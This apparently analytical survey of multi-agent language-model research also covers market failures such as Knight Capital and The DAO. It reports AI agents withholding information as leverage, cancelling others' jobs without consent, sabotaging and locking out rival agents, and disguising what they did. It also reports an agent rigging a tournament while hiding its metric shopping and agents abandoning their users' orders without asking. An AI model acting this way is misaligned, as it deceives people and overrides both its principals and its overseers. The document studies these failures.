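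How much the choice of model appears to matter also depends on the range of models tested. Dochkina's three strong models are fairly close in ability. In another part of the same study, with roles fixed in advance, the average mark ranged from 0.357 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.978 for DeepSeek, a much larger difference than any protocol made. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got only 0.689 there, well below the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini, so the ranking of the models also depended on how the team was arranged.

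### Unwilling or unable

A team may perform badly because its agents can't do their part or because they don't help each other. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, found a way to tell these causes apart. In their game, ten copies of a model hold 100 pieces of information between them. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces, and a public directory shows who has what. Agents can ask for pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as they like at no cost, and all are told to maximise the group's total revenue.

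The best policy is a simple one in which each agent asks for everything it needs, sends whatever others request, and submits each task as soon as it is complete. Pieces requested in one round arrive in time for the next, so in 20 rounds ten agents can complete about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A program that followed this policy completed 204.

Yadav and colleagues then replaced half of each agent's job with a program. In one version, the program made all the requests and the agents only had to answer them, so a poor result pointed to a failure to share. In the other, the program answered every request truthfully, so a poor result pointed to a failure to ask or to submit. The table gives completed tasks as a percentage of the program's 204.

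| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o3 both did badly in the normal game, for opposite reasons. Gemini shared information readily but was poor at asking and submitting. o3 could ask and submit very well but often didn't share. Explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage appeared in 39% of o3's private notes. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although nobody in the game could buy or sell anything.

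The diagnosis is less certain for o3-mini. It answered 95% of requests in the normal game, so it did not seem unwilling to answer them, but its score fell from 50% to 17% when a program automated the requests, asking every holder for every missing piece in every round. o3-mini may have handled so many requests badly, or treated them differently from requests that another agent had chosen to send.

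The effects of the remedies also fit the diagnosis only roughly. A bonus for each piece of information sent, worth a tenth of a task, nearly tripled o3's output to about half the maximum, which is consistent with o3 having lacked a reason to share. Three short instructions spelling out the best policy doubled GPT-5-mini's output, more than the bonus did. This is unexpected because such instructions should mainly help models that don't know what to do, and GPT-5-mini had already asked for information and submitted its work almost perfectly. One of the instructions was to send information on request, so it may have corrected a misunderstanding of what cooperating meant. Hiding the other agents' earnings also helped GPT-5-mini but reduced Claude Sonnet 4's output by 15%, perhaps because Claude had been using their earnings to follow the group's progress.

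Across the eight models tested, all from 2025, general ability barely correlated with cooperation score, though eight models are too few to rule out a correlation. Later models may have less trouble with sharing, since the newer Mythos 5 did much better than the others in Anthropic's fact-pooling test.

### How much of a gain is chance

Small differences between teams can easily arise by chance. In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) tested two ways for agents to share their failures. Claude Haiku 4.5 played a shop's customer-service agent in 100 tasks and attempted each twice. After a failed attempt, the system stored the agent's last three actions. On the second attempt, one version of the system summarised these actions at the start, another attached a warning whenever the agent repeated one of them, and a third ignored them.

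On the first attempt nothing had been stored, so the warning version and the version without sharing were effectively identical. But the version without sharing succeeded on 21 tasks that the warning version failed, and the warning version succeeded on 11 that the other failed, a difference of ten percentage points. When Kaliyev and Maryanskyy repeated the whole experiment, each version succeeded on 13 tasks that the other failed. The difference between the summary and warning versions was 18 points and statistically significant in the first experiment, but −3 points in the second.

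The combined results suggest that chance differences on this benchmark could plausibly be as large as 12 to 15 points. Of ten published gains from new ways of coordinating agents, seven were smaller than that. Those seven may still be real, since they come from other models, tasks and measures. In a smaller test with an airline's customers, the chance differences were close to zero. But before reporting a six-point gain from one run, a researcher should run the same system twice to see how much its scores differ.

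Measuring gains reliably takes many tasks. The public version of this benchmark has 114, but an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 10 points requires about 250, even if both systems attempt the same ones. Detecting a gain of 5 points would take about 1,000.

The larger results in this section are harder to attribute to chance. Dochkina found the same advantage for the Sequential protocol in three models with 120 tasks each, and the gap between 85% and 36% in the fact-pooling test comes from 400 discussions per model. The two Fermat runs differ enormously, but each was done only once. Repeating the November run would at least show how much the time and proof length vary under the same conditions.

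On the second attempt, when the stored failures could have helped, all three of Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's versions succeeded 54% of the time. One possible reason is that the store recorded what had failed but not why. If an agent couldn't cancel order 123 because it had shipped, the system would warn the next agent about cancelling order 123, but not about order 456, which had shipped too. To help with a new order, the record would have to include the rule that shipped orders can't be cancelled. Working that out takes some understanding, either from the agent that writes the record or from a designer who tells it what to look for.

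### When one agent is better

Dividing work among agents always creates a need to pass information between them, which a single agent avoids. In the fact-pooling test, one agent with all the facts beat every group, including the groups of Mythos 5 agents. If one agent can hold everything relevant to a decision, it's hard to see what splitting the facts among four agents would gain. The other three may not add much independent judgement either, since copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes.

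Whether extra agents help also depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 180 combinations of models, tasks and agent arrangements, all with matched budgets. Extra agents helped on tasks that split into separate parts, but they could make the results much worse on tasks where each step depends on the last and requires many tools. Matching the budgets matters because a team of ten with ten times the budget of one agent may succeed because of the larger budget.

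In Anthropic's search for security flaws in 15 open-source programs, a team of 45 agents that shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings found 266 flaws, while agents that worked separately found 21. But the team used about four times as many tokens, and about half of the flaws it found were in code that the separate agents had not been told to search. In the code that both searched, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. They found only 12 flaws in common, so a company that wants to find as many as possible has reason to use both.

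The benefit of adding agents is also limited. In one of Dochkina's experiments, going from 64 agents to 256 did not change the quality of the work, and in the largest teams about 45% of the agents chose to contribute nothing. The tasks were simple, so harder ones might have led more agents to contribute.

Speed is the clearest argument for a team. At the average pace of the November agents, a single agent would have needed 28,700 hours, more than three years, to write the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lin also argues that an agent working alone on a large project has to remember both the overall goal and the detail in front of it, and gradually loses track of one or the other. He suspects that Cursor's teams benefit more from dividing up what each agent has to remember than from working in parallel. If he is right, the same planners with only one worker active at a time should produce equally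 good software, but more slowly.

Impressive projects often lack a comparison with a single agent. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can compile Linux, at a cost of $20,000. This shows that a team could do the job. Testing whether the job needed a team would require giving a single agent the same $20,000 and as much time as it needed.

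## Language-model agents that serve different people

Each team in the last section had one owner, who could put the team's common goal in a prompt. When agents act for different people, each agent also needs to know what its own person wants, which often only that person knows. Economists use the word "principal" for the person or organisation that an agent represents. A shopper's agent can fail her by bargaining badly, or by bargaining well for something she doesn't want. Better market rules may help with the first failure but not the second.

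### A market for office clutter

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in which copies of Claude traded the belongings of 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office. Each volunteer had a $100 budget, and Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they would sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

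Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel but carried out the trades from only one. In two versions, including the real one, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The people, goods and instructions stayed the same, so this was a replacement test on the agents.

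In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Forty-four items sold in both mixed markets, once by Opus and once by Haiku, and they fetched $3.64 more on average when Opus sold them. One broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did. Across all 782 deals in the four markets, Opus got an estimated $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid an estimated $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. Anthropic cautions that Opus may also have found better opportunities, in which case the figures overstate its skill at haggling.

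These price differences affect only how people divide a gain. Extra deals could have increased the total gain, but there is no clear sign that they did. The four markets averaged about 196 deals, and the real one, with Opus on every side, had 186. Some of the extra deals Opus made may have been ones Haiku would otherwise have made.

### What the losers noticed

After the trading, participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Participants also ranked their results from all four markets without being told which models had represented them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents might be worse off without realising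 it.

The fairness ratings support this conclusion better than the rankings do. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so a split of 17 to 11 is compatible with no preference or with a fairly strong one. The rankings also reflect more than price. Someone who gets a bicycle she wanted from Haiku and a lamp she doesn't need from Opus could reasonably rank Haiku first, even if she paid $3 too much for the bicycle. The participants could compare four sets of results, but in an ordinary market a person sees only the deal her own agent made, which makes a bad price harder to notice.

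### Asking an agent to bargain hard

Some participants asked their agents to be friendly to colleagues, while others wanted them to start with very low offers. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1, which could easily be chance. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more, which could also be chance. The agents could follow instructions about style. When one employee asked his agent to act like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, it kept up the act throughout.

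Instructions may still make a difference. The p-value for aggressive buyers implies a margin of error of about $4 either way, so these buyers may have saved as much as $3, more than the estimated saving from using Opus. Participants also chose their own instructions, whereas Anthropic assigned the models at random in the mixed markets. People who ask for hard bargaining may differ from their colleagues in what they own and how much they want to sell it.

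Other evidence suggests that style can matter. MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that "warmer" agents achieved better outcomes in MIT's international negotiation competition. Anthropic notes some tension between its result and work by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's prompting strategies affect how well their agents do. Perhaps telling an agent to be tough is useless but other instructions help.

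A larger study may soon give better estimates of the differences between models. Yale University has analysed 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026). A sample that large should reveal differences too small to detect with 44 items. Yale said on 5 December that the analysis helps explain which system comes out ahead and why, but named neither the models nor the winner. Simulations are less useful for testing whether an agent knows what its principal wants, because researchers usually have to write those wants down for it.

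### Five minutes about books

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured that knowledge directly in a second market. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books on an open floor. Each participant also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared this ranking with the one their agent produced. The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs of books.

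Ten books make 45 pairs. A random ranking would get about 22 of them right, and the agents got about 27. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and it may be, but a swap involves two people and therefore two chances to be wrong. Suppose two agents swap books because each believes that its person would prefer the other's, and each belief has an independent 61% chance of being right. Both people gain in 37% of such swaps, one gains and the other loses in 48%, and both lose in 15%. Random swaps would give 25%, 50% and 25%. (The real figures would depend on the books, since it is easier to tell a favourite from a book someone would hate than to separate two similar novels.)

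Better haggling would not change those percentages. This fits Anthropic's finding that agents on the trading floors traded well, and that most of the shortfall came from information they lacked about their participants. When Anthropic reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did, as in Project Deal. But if missing information accounts for more of the shortfall than bad trading does, a longer interview may help a person more than a stronger model would.

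A short interview can leave out facts an agent needs, as one purchase in Project Deal shows. An agent bought its person a snowboard identical to one he already owned. It had judged his taste very well, but it didn't know he had the snowboard, and the experiment's rules prevented it from asking him before it closed the deal.

An auction could reduce the advantage of having a better negotiator. *Virtual Agent Economies*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), considers auctions as a way to allocate resources fairly and settle conflicting preferences among agents, and warns that agent markets could increase inequality. In a strategy-proof auction, an agent does best by bidding what it thinks the item is worth to the person it represents, so skill at haggling doesn't help. But the auction won't correct an agent's mistake about that value. If the agent thinks a second snowboard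 is worth $60 to someone who has no use for one, it will bid $60.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

Traders can walk away from a bad deal. People who share a budget or a calendar cannot avoid affecting one another, even if their agents never speak. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared two ways of representing such people. In one, a single agent called the coordinator received everybody's requests. In the other, each person had a separate agent, and the agents could exchange messages. Up to five models took part, in 77 scenarios spread over four environments:

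- **Token budget:** 4 to 16 researchers want to run jobs overnight on a shared allowance of language-model tokens, which is too small for all of them. In one scenario, four people have jobs needing 288 million tokens and an allowance of 100 million.
- **Release queue:** four programmers each want a correction added to a shared program before a deadline, but the machines that test the changes can't process them all in time.
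- **Clinic:** urgent patients call a fully booked clinic. To see one of them in time, the clinic has to move a routine patient to another day.
- **Group orders:** 4 to 16 people share a meal order or book a trip together, and one of them makes a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish.

The table gives the results for two Claude models. For the budget and the queue, the figures are percentages of the highest achievable value. For the clinic, they are the percentage of urgent cases in which the patient got an appointment by the deadline and the displaced patient got a new one.

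| Environment | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Release queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the group orders, the coordinator fulfilled the particular request about twice as often as separate agents did, partly because it started with everyone's requests. That may be hard to arrange in practice, since patients may not want one program to handle all their medical details, and rival companies are unlikely to share an agent.

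A good result for the group can also be a bad one for a particular principal. In the token environment, agents based on GPT-5.6 and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, because the score counts the total value of finished work. The researcher whose job disappeared would probably judge the matter differently. (Another language model decided whether there had been consent, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its decisions against human ones.)

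### Why the same repair did not work everywhere

In the token environment, large teams mostly did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Adding a leader agent with no jobs of its own improved results at every team size, even when it could only give advice and not change jobs. Teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator when the leader was also told to rank jobs by value. Adding the leader changed the goal as well as the organisation, because the leader was told to maximise the total value of the work and the researchers' own agents were not.

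The release queue helps to separate the two. Left to themselves, the teams rarely put valuable corrections first. When every agent received the release manager's order of priority, and a leader began by dropping the last correction on the list, both models reached 97%. Opus 5 did about as well with the priorities alone. Sonnet 5 also did well without a leader if its agents were told to drop the last correction. So the agents most needed a decision about whose work came first. They could not have reached that decision just by knowing their own principals perfectly, because each programmer can say how much she wants her correction but not how it compares with her colleagues'.

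At the clinic, the reason separate agents failed depended on the model. When callers gave all the facts about an urgent patient at once, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 93% of cases with separate agents and 97% with a coordinator. When the facts arrived over several calls, separate agents succeeded in only 57% and the coordinator in 93%, so that model's agents seem to have failed at putting the facts together. With Opus 5, separate agents did worse than a coordinator by similar amounts whether the facts arrived together or over several calls. In 80% of the cases its separate agents missed when the facts were scattered, some agent had all the facts by the end, and in 57% the agent that acted last for the patient had them. Many of these patients got an appointment on a later day because the agents were reluctant to displace a routine patient.

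Opus 5's agents succeeded in 81% of cases when they could share information only through patient notes and the calendar, compared with 70% when they could also send messages. Success rose from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5 when the agents were told to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from relatives and other callers, and make the booking before ending the call. Both improved rates are higher than the coordinator's, but the coordinator didn't have these instructions and might have improved with them too.

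The insistence on same-day appointments settled a conflict between principals. An agent that protects a routine patient's booking is serving that patient, but the instructions gave priority to the urgent patient's claim. The people who wrote the clinic's procedures had to make that judgement because none of the callers' agents had the authority to make it.

The group orders failed for a more mechanical reason, because messages waited in a queue. In at least 94% of the completed orders, someone had sent the particular request to the agent that placed the order, but the request had reached that agent's working context before it ordered in only 47 to 67% of cases. The agent honoured the request 56 to 68% of the time if it had arrived by then, and 19 to 36% of the time if it hadn't.

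Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed orders with several changes. The table shows the percentage of reruns that honoured the request.

| Change | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 30 |
| Only a leader may place the order | 47 | 29 |
| No order until the agent has read its messages | 73 | 62 |
| The same, with notes on each item and confirmation by its owner | 79 | 72 |

Without the first row, the leader would have seemed to rescue nearly half of the failed Opus 5 orders, but chance alone rescued almost as many. A leader that places an order before reading its messages makes the same mistake as any other agent. The rule that worked is part of the infrastructure, and no agent had to understand why orders had been going wrong. That rule could not solve every problem. Agents also changed or removed other people's choices in about two-thirds to three-quarters of the runs, and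 in more than half of the Claude runs they made unfounded claims about people.

### Three orders for one codebase

The users in *Worse Together* could in principle reach a compromise. Anthropic's study of emerging multi-agent systems, which also included the game-building teams, gave three agents orders that they could not all carry out. A Python program ran on a shared machine, and three copies of the same model each had instructions to rewrite it in a different language. None initially knew about the others. Each run lasted up to four hours, and each model went through 120 runs.

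Every model tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents undid one another's work, interfered with one another's programs and access, and sometimes disguised what they were doing. An agent that finds its changes gone has evidence of interference, but these agents escalated the conflict because they failed to consider that another person might have given a legitimate order that conflicted with theirs.

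Anthropic classified a run as ending by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one withdrew, and by truce if all of them agreed on a resolution. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 either ended by force or reached none of the three endings, including dozens that were still unresolved when time ran out.

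The truce rate for Mythos 5 describes only how the runs ended. In some of them, as in some runs with the earlier Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out before reversing this and agreeing to a truce. Anthropic found that more capable models could take forceful action more quickly, so a high truce rate doesn't mean that the agents did little damage beforehand. Counting the changes each agent destroyed before the truce would also be useful.

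In many truces, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked a person to intervene. An agent can do this without knowing which language is best, as long as it recognises that its principal's order conflicts with someone else's and that it has no authority to choose between them.

### The tournament

In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 decided for themselves which order to follow. They agreed to test the program's performance in each language and let the winner keep the codebase. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, expected to win. It looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The agents working in Go and TypeScript lost and gave up their users' instructions.

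This worked well as a way to end a conflict. The agents found a rule they could all accept, and the losers kept their word even though their agreement, unlike the contracts described earlier, was not enforced. Whether the tournament served their users depends on facts the agents didn't have. Suppose each user values the program at 10 in her chosen language, 6 in either of the others, 7 if it stays in Python, and 0 while the sabotage continues. In a fair tournament, each language has an equal chance of winning.

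| Outcome | Rust user | Go user | TypeScript user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage continues | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Program stays in Python | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Fair tournament, on average | 7.3 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Tournament that Rust is sure to win | 10 | 6 | 6 |

With these values, all three users would prefer a fair tournament to leaving the program alone, and even the biased tournament is better for everyone than continued sabotage. But the Go and TypeScript users would do better with the original program than with the biased tournament, so their agents should have refused it and stopped to ask. Small changes in the users' preferences would also change these rankings. If the Go user's team can't maintain a program in Rust or TypeScript, she may value a version in either language at only 1. Her average from a fair tournament would then be 4, below the 7 she gets from the original program. A performance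 test would not reveal that problem, because it measures only how well the program runs.

A defender of the tournament could reply that agents are useful because they settle things without asking a person every time. That is a good reason to let them agree on file names or the order of two changes, but it is weaker when an agent gives up its whole task and leaving the program in Python for a few hours would do little harm. Similarly, lawyers can negotiate a settlement, but the client decides whether to accept it.

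The agreement also creates a problem if the Go user returns and repeats her order, because her agent must then either break its promise to the other agents or refuse her. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that a group need not be corrigible, or open to correction by people, even if each of its members is. Here each agent might obey its own user, yet no user could reverse the result without restarting the conflict.

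Someone with authority over the shared machine could have settled the matter by choosing a language. When companies deal with each other, there may be no such person. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. He would prefer several institutions with different powers, as in existing markets. He also asks whether a person harmed by a decision that emerged from many agents could reach anyone able to put it right.

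## When the designers' assumptions no longer hold at deployment

Anyone fixing a system needs to know how it was supposed to work, and usually its designers once knew. The engineers who designed the office tower's lift could have explained its dispatching rules. But engineers retire, a restaurant opens on the top floor, or the owner installs a control program unlike any the engineers had planned for. The rules stay the same, but the understanding behind them has either left with the engineers or applies to conditions or agents that no longer exist.

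### Knight Capital's forgotten code

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software sent so many mistaken orders in 45 minutes that the firm lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, traced the causes back nine years in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013).

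Knight's router was a program that broke customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. If a customer wanted 300 shares, the router might send three orders for 100 each. One of its functions, called Power Peg, relied on a counter that added up the shares already traded and stopped the orders at 300. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's sequence and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

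In 2012 Knight's programmers wrote new code so that customers could join a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors. To mark orders for the scheme, they reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched on Power Peg. They meant to delete Power Peg at the same time. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and no rule required a colleague to check.

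When the market opened, the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders after the customer's order had been filled because its counter no longer worked. Knight made about 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, an average of nearly 19,000 per order.

The servers amount to an accidental replacement test, since all eight received the same kind of order and only the code differed. The missed server was only one of the causes, though. The technician's mistake would probably have done little harm if Knight had deleted Power Peg in 2003, tested it in 2005 or chosen a new flag in 2012. Whoever moved the counter needed to know that unused code depended on it, and whoever reused the flag needed to know what it could still switch on. Nobody brought these facts together, whether or not the programmers who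 wrote Power Peg still worked at Knight.

From about 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 e-mails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. A reader would also have needed to know what Power Peg was to recognize the warning.

Staff tried to fix the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers still had Power Peg, so flagged orders now started it there too, and the losses grew.

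Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise. It changed that desk's system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. Knight later paid $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first case under a rule on market access.

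### A selling program that ignored the price

People still knew how the program behind the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 worked. At 2:32 that afternoon, a mutual fund company set it to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The program was meant to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to a joint report by two US regulators quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues.

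A program that sells 9% of the previous minute's trading volume works as intended if heavy trading means there are many willing buyers. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then resell contracts to one another and the volume reaches 20,000, the program sells 1,800, although no new long-term buyer has arrived.

The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. If it met its target, roughly 390,000 contracts changed hands in that time. Yet Kirilenko and colleagues, who had records of every trade and the accounts behind it, found that the fast traders and other short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts that day or in the three days before. These traders could pass contracts along quickly but could not absorb a sale of 75,000.

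When prices fell, the fast traders' holdings moved with prices in the same way as on the previous three days, whereas the pattern for slower market makers changed. So a sudden change in the fast traders' behaviour can't explain the crash. Their ordinary behaviour had a different result during such a large sale.

By 2:45:28, buyers' waiting orders had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning. At that moment the exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise. But the pause covered only the E-mini, and some individual shares and funds kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices that differed by at least 60% from those at 2:40. By 3:08 most prices had recovered.

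The explanation took much longer to settle. The regulators' staff released their main findings on 30 September 2010, according to the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. Almost five years after the crash, the CFTC (2015) alleged that a British trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, had helped create the conditions for it by manipulating the market. In 2016, the CFTC announced that he had admitted to manipulating E-mini prices on at least 12 days, including the day of the crash. His admission does not establish how much of the fall he caused.

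### A fund that paid the same share repeatedly

The DAO was an investment fund with no managers. It consisted of programs on Ethereum, a ledger that many computers maintain together and that can run programs as well as record payments. In May 2016, investors put in more than $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, and were to vote on which projects to support.

An investor who wanted to leave could use a function called "split" to move her share into a smaller fund, known as a child DAO. In simplified form, the code paid out the share and then set the investor's balance to zero. That order is safe if the recipient can only receive money, but on Ethereum the recipient may be a program that runs as soon as a payment arrives. An attacker's program requested another split at that moment, before the balance was set to zero, so The DAO's code paid the full share again. With a share of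 10 ether, four requests, each made before the previous one finished, would pay out 40 ether.

On 17 June 2016 the attacker took about 3.6 million ether in this way, around a third of the fund. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's creator, explained the method the same day in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016). Two days later he published a list of known contract failures, *Thinking About Smart Contract Security* (2016), in which he put The DAO and one other contract under "re-entrancy", or "A calling B calling A".

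Three days before the attack, CoinDesk's *Leaderless DAO Put to the Test Following Ethereum Vulnerability* (2016) reported that a recursive call could let someone drain many times their entitlement from The DAO's dividend payments. According to WithSecure (2016), a computer security company, one of the fund's creators had written that a similar bug elsewhere did not put The DAO at risk. The designers were still present and knew about this type of fault, but they were wrong about their own code. The kind of agent involved had not changed either, because the fund had always accepted arbitrary programs as investors. The designers' assumption failed because they had well-behaved investors in mind, and one investor exploited the fault.

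Fortune (2016) printed part of an open letter in which someone who said he was the attacker argued that he had "rightfully claimed" the ether by using a feature of the code. If the code is the entire agreement, he has a point. But the investors thought they were buying shares in a fund, and hardly any can have intended to offer a third of it to whoever found the right sequence of requests.

The attacker could not withdraw the ether from the child DAO for about 27 days. Meanwhile, the computer science blog Hacking Distributed (2016) reported, volunteers used the same exploit to move the remaining ether into their own fund for safekeeping. In July most of Ethereum's users adopted a new version of the ledger, which moved the money to a contract where investors could reclaim it. Others rejected the change and kept the old ledger running as Ethereum Classic.

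### Harnesses built for weaker models

Language-model agents are a clearer case of agents changing while the rules written for them stay the same, because companies release new models every few months. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warned that harnesses "encode assumptions about what Claude can't do on its own", and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve.

Its example concerns the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached the limit, so engineers made the harness clear the window from time to time and hand the next agent a record of the work so far. Anthropic explained in another article that summarising the older text without a fresh start had not been enough. The resets made the harness more complicated, slower and more expensive to run. Claude Opus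 4.5 did not have the problem, so the resets added these drawbacks without any benefit.

An outdated fix like this is easy to miss because the agent may perform well with it. Engineers have to switch the resets off to learn whether a new model needs them. They also have to know that the resets were added to correct one model's habit and are not a general requirement.

Anthropic's solution was to divide the system into three parts with fixed connections between them. The session is a permanent log of everything that happens. The harness calls the model and passes on its requests to use tools. The sandbox is where the model runs code and edits files. Engineers can replace any part without rebuilding the others, much as a program can read a file without its author knowing what kind of disk will hold it.

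The harness, the session log and the sandbox previously shared one container, a self-contained environment on a server. If the container failed, the session was lost, and engineers could not easily distinguish a harness bug from a network fault or a failed container. Now that they are separate, a new harness can read the log and continue from the last event. If a sandbox fails, the model receives an error message and can request a new sandbox. Sessions also start faster because they no longer wait for a container they may not need, and the typical wait for the first word of a response fell by about 60%.

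That figure measures speed, not how quickly anyone notices a stale assumption. Fixed connections make a stale assumption easier to remove, and they rest on fewer assumptions in the first place. In the spirit of the Wilson doctrine, they don't depend on guesses about what a future model will find difficult. But they still rest on the assumption that the model will need a log and somewhere to run code.

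Unnecessary resets waste money, but assuming that a model is too weak to misuse something is more dangerous. In the old arrangement, code written by the model ran alongside the passwords and keys it needed for other services. An obvious precaution is to tightly limit what those keys can do, but Anthropic points out that this assumes Claude can't do much with a limited key, and Claude keeps getting more capable. The engineers instead moved the keys to where the model's code can't reach them, which should protect them for longer because it depends less on how capable the model is.

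### What a few seconds of delay can do

Cooperation can also weaken when neither the agents nor the rules change. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) changed only how long an agent's actions took to reach the other player. They also propose dividing any system of cooperating agents into five layers, and illustrate this with robots and driverless vehicles at a road junction.

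| Layer | What it might do at the junction |
|---|---|
| Mechanism design | set a speed limit and reward vehicles for giving way |
| Monitoring and enforcement | suspend vehicles that break the rules |
| Agents | refuse entry to vehicles likely to drive dangerously |
| Message protocol | decide who can speak, when and for how long |
| Computing and communication resources | move the server so that all vehicles have equal delays |

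Everything here except the agents is infrastructure in the broader sense used so far. Nishimoto and colleagues argue that researchers have largely neglected computing and communication resources.

In one experiment, two copies of a language model played a Prisoner's Dilemma for 60 seconds and could switch between cooperating and defecting every second. Mutual cooperation gave each agent 3 points, and an agent that defected against a cooperator scored 5. Each agent had instructions to maximise its own reward, and its prompt mentioned the delay but did not suggest exploiting it.

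An agent that defects can collect 2 extra points a second until retaliation takes effect, so it gains about 10 points with a 5-second delay but only about 2 with no delay. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 both cooperated most with no delay. Mutual cooperation fell substantially at 5 and 10 seconds, then partly recovered at 15 and 20. Mutual defection hardly changed, so most of the lost cooperation became exploitation, where one agent cooperates while the other defects.

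One agent wrote of its opponent, "They didn't retaliate against my defection, which indicates patience", and defected again. It had mistaken the effect of a slow connection for patience, although its prompt described the delay.

Nishimoto and colleagues think cooperation recovers at long delays because the agents go through fewer rounds of exploitation and revenge. To check this, they simulated simple players that usually copied their opponent's last move. When the players didn't copy, they were more likely to defect the longer the delay. With suitable settings, these players reproduced the pattern. The original agents' memory may also have contributed. Those agents saw only the last 15 seconds of changes, so with a 20-second delay, an agent's own defection had dropped out of its history by the time the retaliation arrived. Repeating the experiment with a longer history would show whether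 this mattered.

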